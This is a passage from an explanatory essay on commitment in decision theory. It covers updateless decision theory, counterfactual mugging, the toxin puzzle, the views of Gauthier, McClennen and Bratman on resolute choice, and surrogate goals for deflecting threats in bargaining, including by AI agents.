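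This flexibility answers one of the arguments for preference change, which is that a taste for sales adapts to shifts in demand better than a rigid contract. An updateless firm could wait until it learned the new demand and then work out which output it would have wanted its rival to expect. If the rival could predict this reasoning, the firm would earn as much as one whose contract tied output to demand, without anyone having to write the terms in advance.

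### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) is the standard test case. Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and can predict what people will do, has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if Omega had predicted that the agent would pay the $100 after tails.

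Refusing is worth nothing in advance, since no money changes hands on either side of the coin. Paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950.

An updateless agent pays Omega even after the coin has landed tails, when paying is a pure loss. Nesov adds that the agent will never meet Omega again, so paying cannot earn it a useful reputation.

An agent that knew about the game beforehand could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused to pay. Nesov rules this out by having Omega explain the game only after the coin toss, when it is also too late for the agent to acquire a preference for paying. Only an agent that already decides in the right way, or already has such a preference, will pay.

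Omega does not have to be a perfect predictor. In Dai's version of the case, paying is best as long as it makes a favourable prediction more likely by more than one percentage point, because the possible loss is a hundredth of the prize. A predictor that is right 51 percent of the time about both payers and refusers would be good enough.

Deterrence has the same structure. The defender accepts a loss if attacked, in exchange for a gain if not attacked, and gets the gain only because the attacker can predict what the defender would do. The main difference is that the defender usually knows about the danger early enough to do something else about it.

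Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented in 2017, is closely related. Its agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function that a predictor may also be computing, and picks the output with the best results overall. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical essay, describes the theory as driven by the intuition that how rational a pattern of behaviour is depends on how good it is for the agent. In one of the essay's examples, a predictor has put money in two transparent boxes. Functional decision theory recommends taking only one, although taking both guarantees an extra $1,000. Almost everyone who takes only one leaves with $1 million, while most who take both leave with $1,000.

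Dai declined to co-author the 2017 paper. In a comment on *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023), Dai explains that the theory relies on working out what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output than it does, and that this may be unnecessary.

### Why changing one's values would add nothing

An agent that expects to make choices it now disapproves of has a reason to modify itself. Supporters of updatelessness think an updateless agent has no such reason, because it already acts as if it had made every commitment it would have wanted to make. LessWrong describes this as a safety advantage, since self-modification is risky.

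In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) proved a version of this claim. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it. An agent following the second policy only pretends to modify itself, and from then on does what the modified agent would have done. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, the two policies have the same expected utility. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification.

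The theorem depends mainly on the condition about outward behaviour, which Demski and colleagues call policy fairness. A world that punished agents for being written in one programming language instead of another would violate it. So would an attacker that inspects the defender's utility function and backs off only if it finds a preference for retaliation. Miller and colleagues had such cases in mind when they said that others may respond to an agent's values themselves, so their argument is compatible with the theorem. Self-modification can help when other parties respond to what the agent wants, but it is unnecessary if they respond only to what the agent would do.

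The theorem is also about an idealised agent. Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and say that no powerful agent could feasibly choose its entire policy in a single computation. With two possible actions and 20 possible observations, there are already more than a million policies to compare. Demski and colleagues proved similar results for Dai's first version, in which the agent considers one observation at a time, but they had to assume that the agent has no serious trouble coordinating with itself.

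### What an updateless agent needs

The agent needs a fixed standpoint from which to score its policies, and which policy scores best can depend heavily on that standpoint. Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented a rival to Omega called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would *refuse* to pay Omega. Let p be the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. Paying is worth $4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000p, so an agent should pay only if p is below about 33 percent. One commenter asked why an agent that can see Omega should still use its old probabilities.

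Demski and colleagues show that whether an agent should use its evidence depends on how the predictor, Omega, reasons. In their variant, Omega asks for $10 after heads and offers $100 after tails. The coin's bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely beforehand, and the agent sees some practice flips. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular flips, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads and pay if it is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the flips it saw and pay. Both answers follow from the same prior standpoint, but the agent has to know which kind of Omega it faces.

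A real machine cannot work out all the consequences of its beliefs at once, so it may not have a sensible prior standpoint. Demski and colleagues warn that its judgements before it has had time to think will be "basically arbitrary". There is little reason to follow a policy that was best by those judgements. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to act as though it had updated whenever that is advantageous, but they do not yet know how to do this.

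The agent also needs some foresight about the situations it might meet. It does not have to list them all in advance, since it can wait for a situation to arise and then ask what it would have committed to. But it must be able to judge how likely the situation was and what else depended on its policy. Proposals for "open-minded" updatelessness are meant to accommodate possibilities the agent had not thought of.

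Someone who is not already updateless also needs a reason to become so. *Disentangling four motivations* considers a general commitment, made today, to act in future as one would now want to have committed to act. That commitment gives no reason to pay an Omega who has already turned up. An agent that cares about what happens in the world where the coin landed heads would have such a reason, but it comes from the agent's values, and an agent that had to acquire this concern in order to pay would be changing its preferences. A third possible reason is that the agent may be a simulation that Omega is running to make its prediction, in which case paying could earn the real agent $10,000.

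### Knowingly choosing a loss

The main objection to this approach is that the agent knowingly makes things worse by its own values. Parfit (2001) made this objection against Gauthier, arguing that even if it may be in people's interests to be trustworthy, it does not follow that they act rationally when they keep a promise they know will be worse for them. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, makes a similar point about earlier and later selves. The earlier self benefits if a predictor expects the later self to cooperate, but the later self gains nothing by cooperating, and DiGiovanni sees no independent reason to judge the later self's success from any perspective except its own.

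Intuitions about counterfactual mugging are unstable. According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, Yudkowsky has argued that most people would agree to pay if Omega often asked such questions in everyday life. Nesov pointed out that the maxim "rationalists should win" could be read as advice to refuse.

McClennen replies by asking why rationality should require separability. If the answer is intuition, McClennen notes, many people have the opposite intuition. An appeal to results fails because agents who obey separability do worse than resolute ones. Decision theorists already advise myopic agents to become sophisticated because sophisticated agents do better. McClennen thinks the same argument should persuade sophisticated agents to become resolute.

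The reply is stronger in a symmetrical version of the mugging. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and afterwards pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that pays either way is certain to end up with $9,900, while one that refuses either way gets nothing. The payer is richer in the actual world, so nobody can object that it gave up real money for the sake of an imaginary world. Yet when Omega asks, refusing still looks $100 better, because what the agent would have done had the coin landed the other way is already settled.

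A critic can accept all of these figures and still say that the payer has a profitable disposition but acts irrationally on it. The results show which way of deciding an agent should want to have, but not that each act it leads to is rational when considered alone. Advocates of policy commitment deny that each act should be considered alone. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests avoiding this dispute by treating the payment as cooperation with one's past self, which leads to the same recommendations without calling them a theory of rational choice.

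Preference change only partly avoids the objection. A defender that relishes retaliation does not knowingly choose a loss after an attack, but judged by its original values, it loses exactly as much as the committed defender, which at least recognizes the loss.

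## The case that resolve alone cannot bind a rational agent

A defender that thinks retaliating after an attack would be irrational may be unable to resolve to retaliate. It could connect itself to an automatic launcher or acquire a taste for revenge. But if it merely decides to follow the policy "retaliate if attacked", it can foresee that after an attack it would get 6 by yielding and 1 by retaliating, and that nothing would hold it to its decision. Philosophers who reason this way deny that a policy alone is a third option alongside external devices and changed preferences.

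Their argument has two premises, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call the "standard view" and the "linking principle". On the standard view, whether an act is rational depends on how the agent ranks its options when it acts, given what it knows then. According to the linking principle, an agent cannot rationally settle on a plan if it expects to have sufficient reason to abandon it when the time comes. The standard view rules out retaliating, and the linking principle then rules out resolving to retaliate. Anyone who thinks resolve can replace a device has to reject or amend one of these premises.

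### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a vial of toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks for the intention at midnight. If it is there, the money is in the person's bank account by ten the next morning, and the person can keep it without drinking the toxin.

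A day's illness is worth enduring for a million dollars, but by tomorrow afternoon the money will either have arrived or not, and drinking the toxin cannot change that. Someone who plans to form the intention tonight and abandon it tomorrow does not really intend to drink. Deciding to drink after all doesn't help, because the person can foresee that the argument against drinking will be just as good tomorrow. Repeating "I will drink that toxin" doesn't help either, because the scanner would still detect no intention to drink.

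Kavka's explanation is that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for *acting*. The million dollars is an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin, but it is not a reason to drink it. Similarly, a large bribe might make someone wish to believe that the Earth is flat, but it would not be evidence for that belief.

The billionaire's contract forbids the person from agreeing to give all their assets to their least favourite political party if they fail to drink, hiring a killer to enforce the plan, having a hypnotist implant the intention, or arranging to forget the relevant facts. Kavka allows that a promise to oneself could help someone who takes pride in never breaking such promises, but that person already has a preference that gives them a reason to drink. Someone without that preference has only willpower left, because the contract rules out outside incentives and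 tampering with the mind. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, rejects the suggestion that an intention is itself a kind of promise to oneself, which would give everyone a reason to drink.

In a footnote to *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis wrote that to implant an intention in oneself, one would have to implant something that motivates the action, which he thought would be a desire. Fulfilling the intention would then be rational only in a minimal sense, since it would satisfy that desire without serving the agent's desires as a whole. On this account, someone who managed to intend to drink the toxin would have changed their preferences.

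Kavka left open whether forming the intention is impossible or just extremely difficult. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, describes continuing disagreement among philosophers about which constraints on intention the puzzle reveals.

### Planning around one's later choices

An agent that accepts both premises can still plan ahead by sophisticated choice, which means considering only the plans it expects to carry out. Strotz's consistent planner uses this method, as does Ulysses when he asks to be tied to the mast.

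A sophisticated agent faced with the billionaire's offer first considers what it will do tomorrow afternoon. It will not drink the toxin then, so it cannot intend tonight to drink it, and the offer is worth nothing to it. If the contract allowed side bets, the agent would bet that it will drink, then drink the toxin and collect the million.

The same reasoning gives the value of commitment in the attack game. Without help, a sophisticated defender expects to yield and get 6. With a device that guarantees retaliation and costs c, it expects to get 10 − 9e − c, where e is again the chance of an attack that nothing could have prevented. The device is worth buying if c is less than 4 − 9e, or 3.1 when e is 0.1. A taste for retaliation is worth just as much by the defender's original values, so a sophisticated defender will choose whichever costs less. It would do better still by relying on willpower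 if that worked, but it does not expect it to.

Sophisticated choice can seem too pessimistic about ordinary temptation. Suppose Ann would like one beer with dinner and then an evening with a book, but she knows that after the first beer she will briefly prefer a second beer to the book. If she has no way to stop herself from ordering it, she must give up either the first beer or the book under sophisticated choice. Many philosophers think she could rationally have one beer and stop.

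### Rational irrationality

If an agent cannot resolve to do what it considers irrational, it might still do well to make itself irrational. Parfit (1984) gave an example in *Reasons and Persons* called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe within five minutes. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over his gold, the robber may kill the whole family anyway, because they could identify the getaway car. If he refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that the threat is real.

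The man drinks a drug that makes him extremely irrational for a short time. He then tells the robber that he loves his children and asks him, for that reason, to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks the robber to go on. Threats no longer work, so the robber can only flee, and he has less reason to fear that the man will note the number of his car.

Parfit argued that on any plausible theory it was rational for the man to take the drug, but that what he does under its influence is still irrational. He called this "rational irrationality". The case is a counterexample to the principle that if it was rational to acquire a motive and would be irrational to lose it, then it cannot be irrational to act on it. The man's drugged behaviour is irrational even though he has every reason to stay drugged while the robber is in the house.

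Another of Parfit's examples involves no drug. Kate is a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She sometimes works until she is exhausted and depressed, which she believes is worse for her. But if she cared less about the books, her work would bore her and her life would be worse overall. Kate thinks it is irrational to work so hard, but she also thinks it would be irrational to weaken the desire that makes her do it, so she accepts the bad spells.

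Parfit was discussing the theory that a rational act best serves the agent's own interests, which need not change when the agent's desires do. If rationality depends on the agent's *present preferences* instead, Kate's overwork is rational, because it serves what she now wants most. Retaliation is also rational for a defender that has come to prefer it. This is why preference change appeals to people who hold the standard view. MacIntosh (2022) compares that view with two of David Gauthier's theories and concludes that an agent should revise its aims. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, it should come to care more about keeping its promises than about what it originally wanted.

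### Becoming someone who would retaliate

Changing one's own preferences can be morally ugly. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) considers defenders who, like the nation in his later work on nuclear deterrence, need a real intention to retaliate against innocent people. As in the toxin puzzle, a rational and good defender has strong reasons to form the intention but cannot form it by making a pledge.

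Strategists had already identified two kinds of "retaliation-agent" to whom a defender could hand control of its threat: people eager to punish the offence and machines programmed to do so. Kavka added a third, the defender's own future self. For example, the defender could enter a re-education programme that it expects to change its values until it is willing to retaliate. Kavka compared the defender to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up the habits of harder-working classmates.

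A defender that succeeds in forming the intention to retaliate will have become someone who puts revenge above innocent lives. Kavka called this self-corruption and argued that it could still be morally right. It could also be wrong for an already vengeful nation to reform if that would remove the intention that prevents an attack.

Bluffing would avoid the problem when it works, and Kavka accepted that it usually has a good chance of working, so there may be few real cases of this kind. Where a bluff might fail, the defender could bluff while also trying to corrupt itself. If the attack were disastrous enough, even a slightly better chance of preventing it would be worth a great deal. Kavka found this argument hard to accept and saw no satisfactory way out of the paradoxes.

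Lewis judged the intention and the act separately, so he saw less to resolve. He thought that a good person who deliberately becomes vengeful to protect others is first good and then evil, and that we don't need a single verdict on the person's whole life.

Lewis also argued that actual nuclear deterrence involves no such paradox. After an attack, a commander would not know how much of the country had survived, how many weapons the enemy had left, or whether a counterattack might stop the war. Retaliation might therefore be justified then. Lewis thought that intending to retaliate only when it would be right was frightening enough to deter anyone.

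This suggests that some defenders need neither remedy. In the attack game, the attacker stays away if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above one half. A defender can therefore deter the attack without binding itself if its ordinary values would lead it to retaliate in most of the situations it might face afterward. The argument does not apply to a government facing kidnappers if everyone can see that paying the ransom would be the smaller loss.

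### Gauthier's defence of drinking the toxin

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) accepted that a rational agent cannot intend to do what it expects to be irrational, and concluded that the standard view must be wrong. In his example, a farmer's crops will be ready next week and a neighbour's a week later. Both would do better harvesting together than alone, but the farmer is about to retire to Florida and will gain nothing by returning the neighbour's help. If the farmer follows the standard view and the neighbour knows it, each will harvest alone.

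Gauthier proposed judging a way of deliberating by how well an agent's life goes when the agent uses it, counting the opportunities it opens as well as the acts it leads to. On his view, an act is rational if a good way of deliberating selects it. A farmer who deliberates this way can sincerely promise to help, and someone offered a million dollars for intending to drink the toxin can form that intention and then drink it.

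Gauthier argued that even Kavka's supporters would agree to be tied to a couch all night with a tube in their mouth if a time lock that released the toxin at eight would convince the donor. Deciding to drink would earn the same money without the uncomfortable night. A critic can agree that this would be better and still doubt that it is possible. Gauthier answers that the doubt depends on a theory that would require rational agents to outwit their own rationality, and that it is better to adopt a theory that does not.

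However, Gauthier holds that a commitment is worth keeping only if the agent will be better off for keeping it than if it had never made one. A commitment to drink the toxin meets this condition, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. A failed threat normally does not, since a defender that retaliates gets 1 and would have got 6 without the threat. Because carrying out such a threat would be irrational, a rational defender cannot sincerely make it. Gauthier accepted that this undermined the earlier defence of deterrence.

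Making the threat part of a wider policy can change the result. Suppose a policy of retaliation deters nine of ten possible attackers and the tenth attacks anyway. If the defender retaliates, it gets 10 for each attacker deterred and 1 for the retaliation, a total of 91. Without the policy it would have yielded to all ten and got 60, so retaliation passes the test. If retaliation were worth −90, the total would be 0 and the threat would fail the test. Gauthier concluded that no rational agent can sincerely make an "apocalyptic" threat, however unlikely the agent is to have to carry it out.

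A rational agent may therefore be unable to adopt the policy that is best in advance. In another of Gauthier's cases, exchanging help with a neighbour has an 80 percent chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20 percent chance of being worth nothing. An unconditional promise to help has an expected value of 6.4, while harvesting alone is worth 5, but in the unlucky case the farmer would have been better off never promising. Unless the promise belongs to a wider policy, the only promise the farmer can sincerely make is to help if things go well, which is not enough to persuade the neighbour to cooperate. By the same reasoning, an agent would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging once the coin had landed tails.

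Parfit objected to a closely related version of the test. Two people who cannot deceive each other are stranded on an island, and one tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The victim acquires a disposition to ignore threats, which once saves the victim's life. Then a rescue party lands. In a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the victim hands over a coconut. Because the disposition has done more good than harm, the test implies that it is rational to refuse and die.

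Gauthier could avoid this result by considering only whether the disposition is useful now, but then the test would no longer support keeping promises, because the retiring farmer gains nothing more from being trustworthy once the neighbour has helped. Parfit added that a policy works because the agent has the right disposition, and that the acts that leave the agent worse off may be only unwelcome side effects.

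### McClennen and Bratman

McClennen also rejected the standard view, but on different grounds. McClennen's resolute agent keeps to its plan without applying Gauthier's test of whether the commitment has benefited it. The MIT notes object that this understates the agent's ability to decide at the time of action, and compare the agent to a machine locked into its plan. In *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, Mele (1996) criticised both Gauthier's and McClennen's accounts of how rational intentions connect to rational acts.

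Michael Bratman agreed with neither of them. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (2009), he starts by observing that people often settle on partial plans in advance, fill in the details later and use the plans to coordinate with others. Such plans would be of little use if every passing desire overturned them. Bratman therefore keeps the linking principle but adds a "no-regret" condition to the standard view. Roughly, it can be rational for an agent to stick to a plan despite a contrary preference if they would be glad at the end to have followed it and would regret having abandoned it.

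Bratman's condition allows Ann to stop after one beer, since she will be glad of it later. Someone who drinks the toxin will regret a day of illness that gained nothing, because the money was already in the bank. The plan to drink it therefore fails the condition, and a clear-headed person still cannot form the intention. A defender that got 1 by retaliating when it could have had 6 by yielding would also regret its choice. Bratman's kind of resolve helps with temporary temptations, but it doesn't make this defender's threat credible.

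### When an agent has no way to bind itself

Defenders of the standard view can blame an agent's poor results on its lack of a device for binding itself. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, argued this about a puzzle in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She enjoys every piece, but if she eats infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden. Whatever she does with the other pieces, eating any one piece cannot turn a finite total into an infinite one, so she is better off eating it. If she reasons this way about every piece, she eats them all and is expelled.

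If Eve could bind herself, she would commit to taking some large finite number of pieces. Arntzenius and colleagues argued that when a decision rule leads to disaster only for agents that cannot bind themselves, the disaster is no objection to the rule. Eve has been perfectly rational and lacks only a way to commit herself.

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) argues that this defence has surprising implications for other disputes in decision theory and should be rejected. The defence would also excuse an agent that takes both boxes from a reliable predictor and leaves with $1,000, because that agent too would have done better if it could have bound itself before the prediction. Meacham explored an alternative rule, under which the agent chooses the act that belongs to the strategy that looked best given its initial beliefs. This rule closely resembles the updateless procedure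 and requires the agent to give up the standard view.

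## The case for adding a harmless goal that attracts threats

An agent that acquires a taste for retaliation, or an enormous aversion to receiving less than $80 out of $100, gains at the other side's expense. The other side may do the same, and then both can end up with nothing. Caspar Oesterheld ran into this problem while studying bargaining between factions with powerful AI systems. Giving an AI strategically useful values looked promising, but it seemed to be just another form of aggressive bargaining. In a conversation with Tobias Baumann, he wondered whether a change of values could be made less bad for the other side.

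A surrogate goal is a new goal that an agent adds to its existing ones, chosen so that failing to achieve it does not harm what the agent originally valued. Others can then threaten the new goal, and carrying out the threat does no real damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* dates the proposal to unpublished work that Oesterheld did there in 2016, and credits Baumann with the name and the first published account in 2017. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, independently considered a similar goal but argued that the agent would delete it.

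### The platinum sphere

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can demand money by threatening to kill her. Alice gives herself a strong desire that nobody make a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. Her utility function changes from U to U + V, where V is a large penalty if such a sphere exists. Bob can now demand money by threatening to make one, which horrifies Alice, and she may well pay. But if she refuses and Bob makes the sphere, she is still alive.

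The surrogate goal removes only the harm from threats that Bob carries out. Alice can still lose money to extortion, and Bob can still gain power from it.

Baumann doubts that people could deliberately change their values like this, although flag burning, which outrages people, might work as a surrogate for harm to their country. The idea is more realistic for AI systems. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a competitor who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about a business unless it leaves the local market. The owner tells the AI agent that handles such decisions to care as much about the competitor burning $100 as about the advertisements. Burning the money costs the competitor the same amount but does not harm the business.

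### What the victim saves

Suppose that meeting a demand costs the victim 5, while an executed threat costs it 20. The victim concedes 70 percent of the time, and the threatener carries out the threat whenever the victim refuses. The victim's expected loss is

0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 9.5.

If the threatener targets a surrogate goal instead, the harm falls from 20 to 0 by the victim's original values, and the expected loss falls to 3.5. The reduction in expected loss equals the chance of refusal multiplied by the original harm, so a victim that always gives in gains nothing from a surrogate goal.

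The threatener expects the same payoff from either threat if it would lose the same amount by carrying out each one and the victim concedes to both equally often. For example, if the victim concedes 70% of the time, and the threatener gains 5 from a concession and loses 2 from carrying out either threat, it expects 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.9 in both cases.

A victim that credibly refused every demand might lose even less, because threateners might leave it alone. But the threateners would then lose their 2.9, which would give them a reason to resist the change. Oesterheld and colleagues see surrogate goals' harmlessness to the other side as an advantage. With a surrogate goal, the victim also doesn't have to judge the strength of its bargaining position. If it instead offered a fixed payment to be left alone, it would have to estimate what the threatener could otherwise have extracted.

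The plan still has the usual conflict between what is best in advance and what is best after the threat. Once Bob has threatened to make the sphere, Alice's original values favour refusing, because by those values the sphere is harmless and paying is a loss of 5. If Bob expects her to reason this way, he will threaten her life instead, and her expected loss returns to 9.5. She therefore has to ensure in advance that she will take the sphere seriously. Adopting the surrogate goal is an improvement only by her original values. By her new utility function she still expects to lose 9.5, because she now counts an executed threat against the surrogate goal as a loss of 20.

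If Alice cares equally about both goals, Bob is indifferent between them and might still threaten her life. She could choose a surrogate goal that makes Bob lose slightly less when he carries out a threat. If he lost 1.9 instead of 2, his expected gain would rise from 2.9 to 2.93. She could also become slightly less willing to concede to threats against her life, but Oesterheld and colleagues warn that this reduced willingness could backfire if the threatener ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence. If Alice conceded to 69 percent of those threats instead of 70 and Bob kept making them, her expected loss would rise from 9.5 to 9.65.

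### Choosing the right goal

Baumann sets out four requirements for the new goal. It should not interfere with the agent's other goals, and it should be "orthogonal" to them, so that nobody can threaten both with a single act. Others must believe the agent cares about it. Adding it should also leave threats against the agent about as attractive as before.

**Non-interference.** Platinum spheres of exactly the right size almost never occur by accident, so Alice can usually forget about them. A *dormant* goal would interfere even less. Alice could install a trigger that adds V only when someone threatens her, so she wouldn't mind spheres that appear for other reasons. The trigger has to distinguish threats from trade, which Baumann considers difficult. For example, a metalworker who already planned to make the sphere might offer to stop for a fee. This is a trade, but it sounds a lot like extortion.

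A dormant goal would also permit a more ambitious version, in which Alice chooses to dread something her original values would welcome. If an executed threat brought her a benefit of 5 instead of a loss of 20, her expected loss would be only 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2. But without the trigger, she would spend her time preventing something she originally wanted. Baumann calls this version particularly brittle.

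**Orthogonality.** "Prevent murder" would be a poor surrogate goal for Alice, because a threat to kill her would target both that goal and her survival. Even with the sphere, Bob might threaten both to make it and to kill her, to put as much pressure on her as possible, and he might do so even if she cared more about the sphere than about her life. Baumann suggests a penalty that grows without limit as the sphere gets larger, so that Bob can raise the stakes by threatening to make a bigger one instead of also threatening her life.

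Bob chooses his threat according to what he believes Alice wants, so she might pretend to care about spheres and then ignore his threats against them. But if he realized she was pretending, he would go back to threatening her life. If she really changes and Bob doesn't believe it, she is no worse off, because she still cares about her life and responds to threats against it. In the comments on *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann gives this as a reason to add a goal and keep the old one.

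Alice should announce the change before she makes it. Afterwards she will dread spheres and want to keep that secret, since telling people could invite threats. An AI system might avoid the problem if others could run a faithful simulation of it, or if its designers gave it the surrogate goal from the start.

Making a surrogate goal credible can interfere with an agent's original goals. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* explains that people often infer an agent's values from its behaviour. Alice looks both ways before crossing the road, but she never does anything about platinum spheres, so others may doubt that she cares about them. She could spend some money on preventing them, but that would leave less for what she originally valued.

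Observers also rely on what they know about similar agents. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* gives the example of a fighter who claims to mind a light tap on the chest more than a punch in the face. The opponent will not believe this, because everyone else minds the punch more. A punch might also knock the fighter unconscious and end the fight, which a tap cannot do.

Baumann prefers a surrogate goal that makes threats neither more nor less profitable. If the goal makes threats less profitable, threateners may punish Alice to discourage her from adopting it. They would target her life, since that is what she cares about while she is deciding. If the goal makes threats more profitable, she encourages extortion. Baumann also suggests adopting the surrogate goal before any tougher measures, such as a commitment never to give in, so that threateners who object to those measures would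 direct their punishment at the surrogate.

Neutrality is hard to maintain because circumstances change. Better mining technology could make the sphere cheap to produce, or demand for platinum elsewhere could make it expensive. Baumann suggests a rule that changes the surrogate with the situation, so that the surrogate is always about as easy to threaten as the original goal.

A surrogate goal may also fail to attract threats when other people share the original goal. Alice's relatives want her to live too, so a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat involving the sphere puts pressure only on her. If each relative adopts an unrelated surrogate, Bob may still prefer the death threat. To prevent this, everyone would have to choose surrogates that are as similar to each other as their original goals are. Baumann does not know how they could coordinate this, and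 suspects that some of them would gain by departing from the scheme.

### When the threatener knows more

If both sides knew how difficult and risky each threat would be to carry out, Alice could make the sphere very slightly more attractive to threaten and lose almost nothing. But Bob may have private information. For instance, he may know a corrupt police officer, which would make killing her less risky than she thinks. He would then threaten her life even though she expected him to prefer threatening the sphere. Alice can allow for this by making the sphere much more attractive to threaten, but that strengthens Bob's bargaining position.

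Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, builds a model of this trade-off. Let θO be the threatener's payoff from carrying out a threat against the original goal, and θS its payoff from carrying out one against the surrogate. The threatener knows both numbers and targets the surrogate when θS is higher. If an executed threat would cost the victim T and the probability of execution is p, the surrogate goal saves the victim

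p × T × P(θS > θO).

To estimate the loss of bargaining power, Baumann uses the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that picks the settlement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over no agreement. With a fully credible threat, the victim concedes (T − C)/2, where C is the threatener's loss from carrying out the threat. If the surrogate lowers C by one unit, the concession rises by half a unit. The victim's expected bargaining loss is half the average of θS − θO, counting negative differences as zero.

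In Baumann's example, θO and θS are normally distributed with means of 0 and µ, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. A higher µ makes the surrogate more attractive to threaten. The table applies Baumann's formulas to a victim with p = 0.3 and T = 20, as in the earlier example.

| µ | Threats deflected | Expected saving | Expected bargaining loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
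| 1 | 76% | 4.6 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 92% | 5.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 98% | 5.9 | 1.5 | 4.4 |

Even a surrogate that is neutral on average, with µ = 0, weakens the victim's bargaining position somewhat, because the threatener can now choose whichever target suits it better. Raising µ from 0 to 2 benefits the victim here, but raising it to 3 does more harm than good. If an executed threat harmed the victim by only 1 instead of 20, the surrogate would leave the victim worse off in every row. The case for a surrogate goal is therefore strongest when executed threats would be disastrous. The model may be too favourable to surrogate goals, since it keeps p fixed even though threats might become more frequent if they were easier to make.

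Uncertainty can stop a surrogate goal from attracting threats even when neither side has secrets. In an example from *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019), the threatener gets 1 − 1/x from threatening a goal with vulnerability x, a measure of how easily threats against that goal succeed. Suppose everyone knows that the original goal has a vulnerability of 2, so threatening it is worth 0.5. If the surrogate's vulnerability is equally likely to be 1 or some higher number, threatening the surrogate is worth less than 0.5, however high that number is. The threatener will stick with the original goal unless the victim can reduce the chance that the surrogate is a poor target. Baumann thinks a victim can more easily raise the threatener's average estimate of the surrogate's vulnerability than make that estimate more certain.

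An agent with a surrogate goal may also want a second one to protect the first, and then a third to protect the second, as the Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation and conflict notes. Each surrogate has to be more attractive to threaten than the last, so the agent could end up giving away much more than it would have with one.

### A new goal or a policy of conceding

Alice might get the same protection without coming to care about platinum. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes a "concession-equivalent" policy, in which the victim responds to threats against a harmless target as it would to threats against something it values, without having to change its preferences.

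More exactly, the policy sets a number k. For any demand, the victim is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal that would make the threatener lose k times as much if carried out. If the policy is perfectly credible, k only needs to be slightly above 1. A larger k compensates the threatener for the risk that the victim will not follow the policy. With k = 1.25, a surrogate threat that the threatener would lose 1.6 by carrying out would succeed 70 percent of the time, the same as an ordinary threat with a loss of 2. The threatener's expected payoff would then be 3.02 instead of 2.9.

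| | Added goal | Concession-equivalent policy |
|---|---|---|
| What Alice wants | U + V | U |
| How she sees an executed surrogate threat | A loss of 20 | No loss |
| Why she sometimes concedes to one | She wants to prevent the sphere | Her policy tells her to |
| What she does about spheres when nobody threatens her | May try to prevent them, unless the goal is dormant | Nothing |
| Her expected loss by her original values | 3.5 | 3.5 |

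The policy avoids having to choose the size of V. If Alice comes to dread the sphere too much, she will concede too often, and if she dreads it too little, Bob will go back to threatening her life. Under the policy, she only has to work out how she would have responded to the corresponding threat against her life. Oesterheld and colleagues have tested this procedure on language models. But she must be willing to give up 5 to prevent something she knows is harmless. Anyone who doubts that resolve can bind a rational agent will doubt that she can do this without an outside commitment device.

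A dormant goal resembles the policy, because Alice ignores spheres until someone threatens her. Once threatened, though, she actually wants to prevent the sphere, whereas under the policy she only acts as if she did. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda allows for either approach. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) extends the underlying idea to games in general, with formal guarantees that no party ends up worse off.

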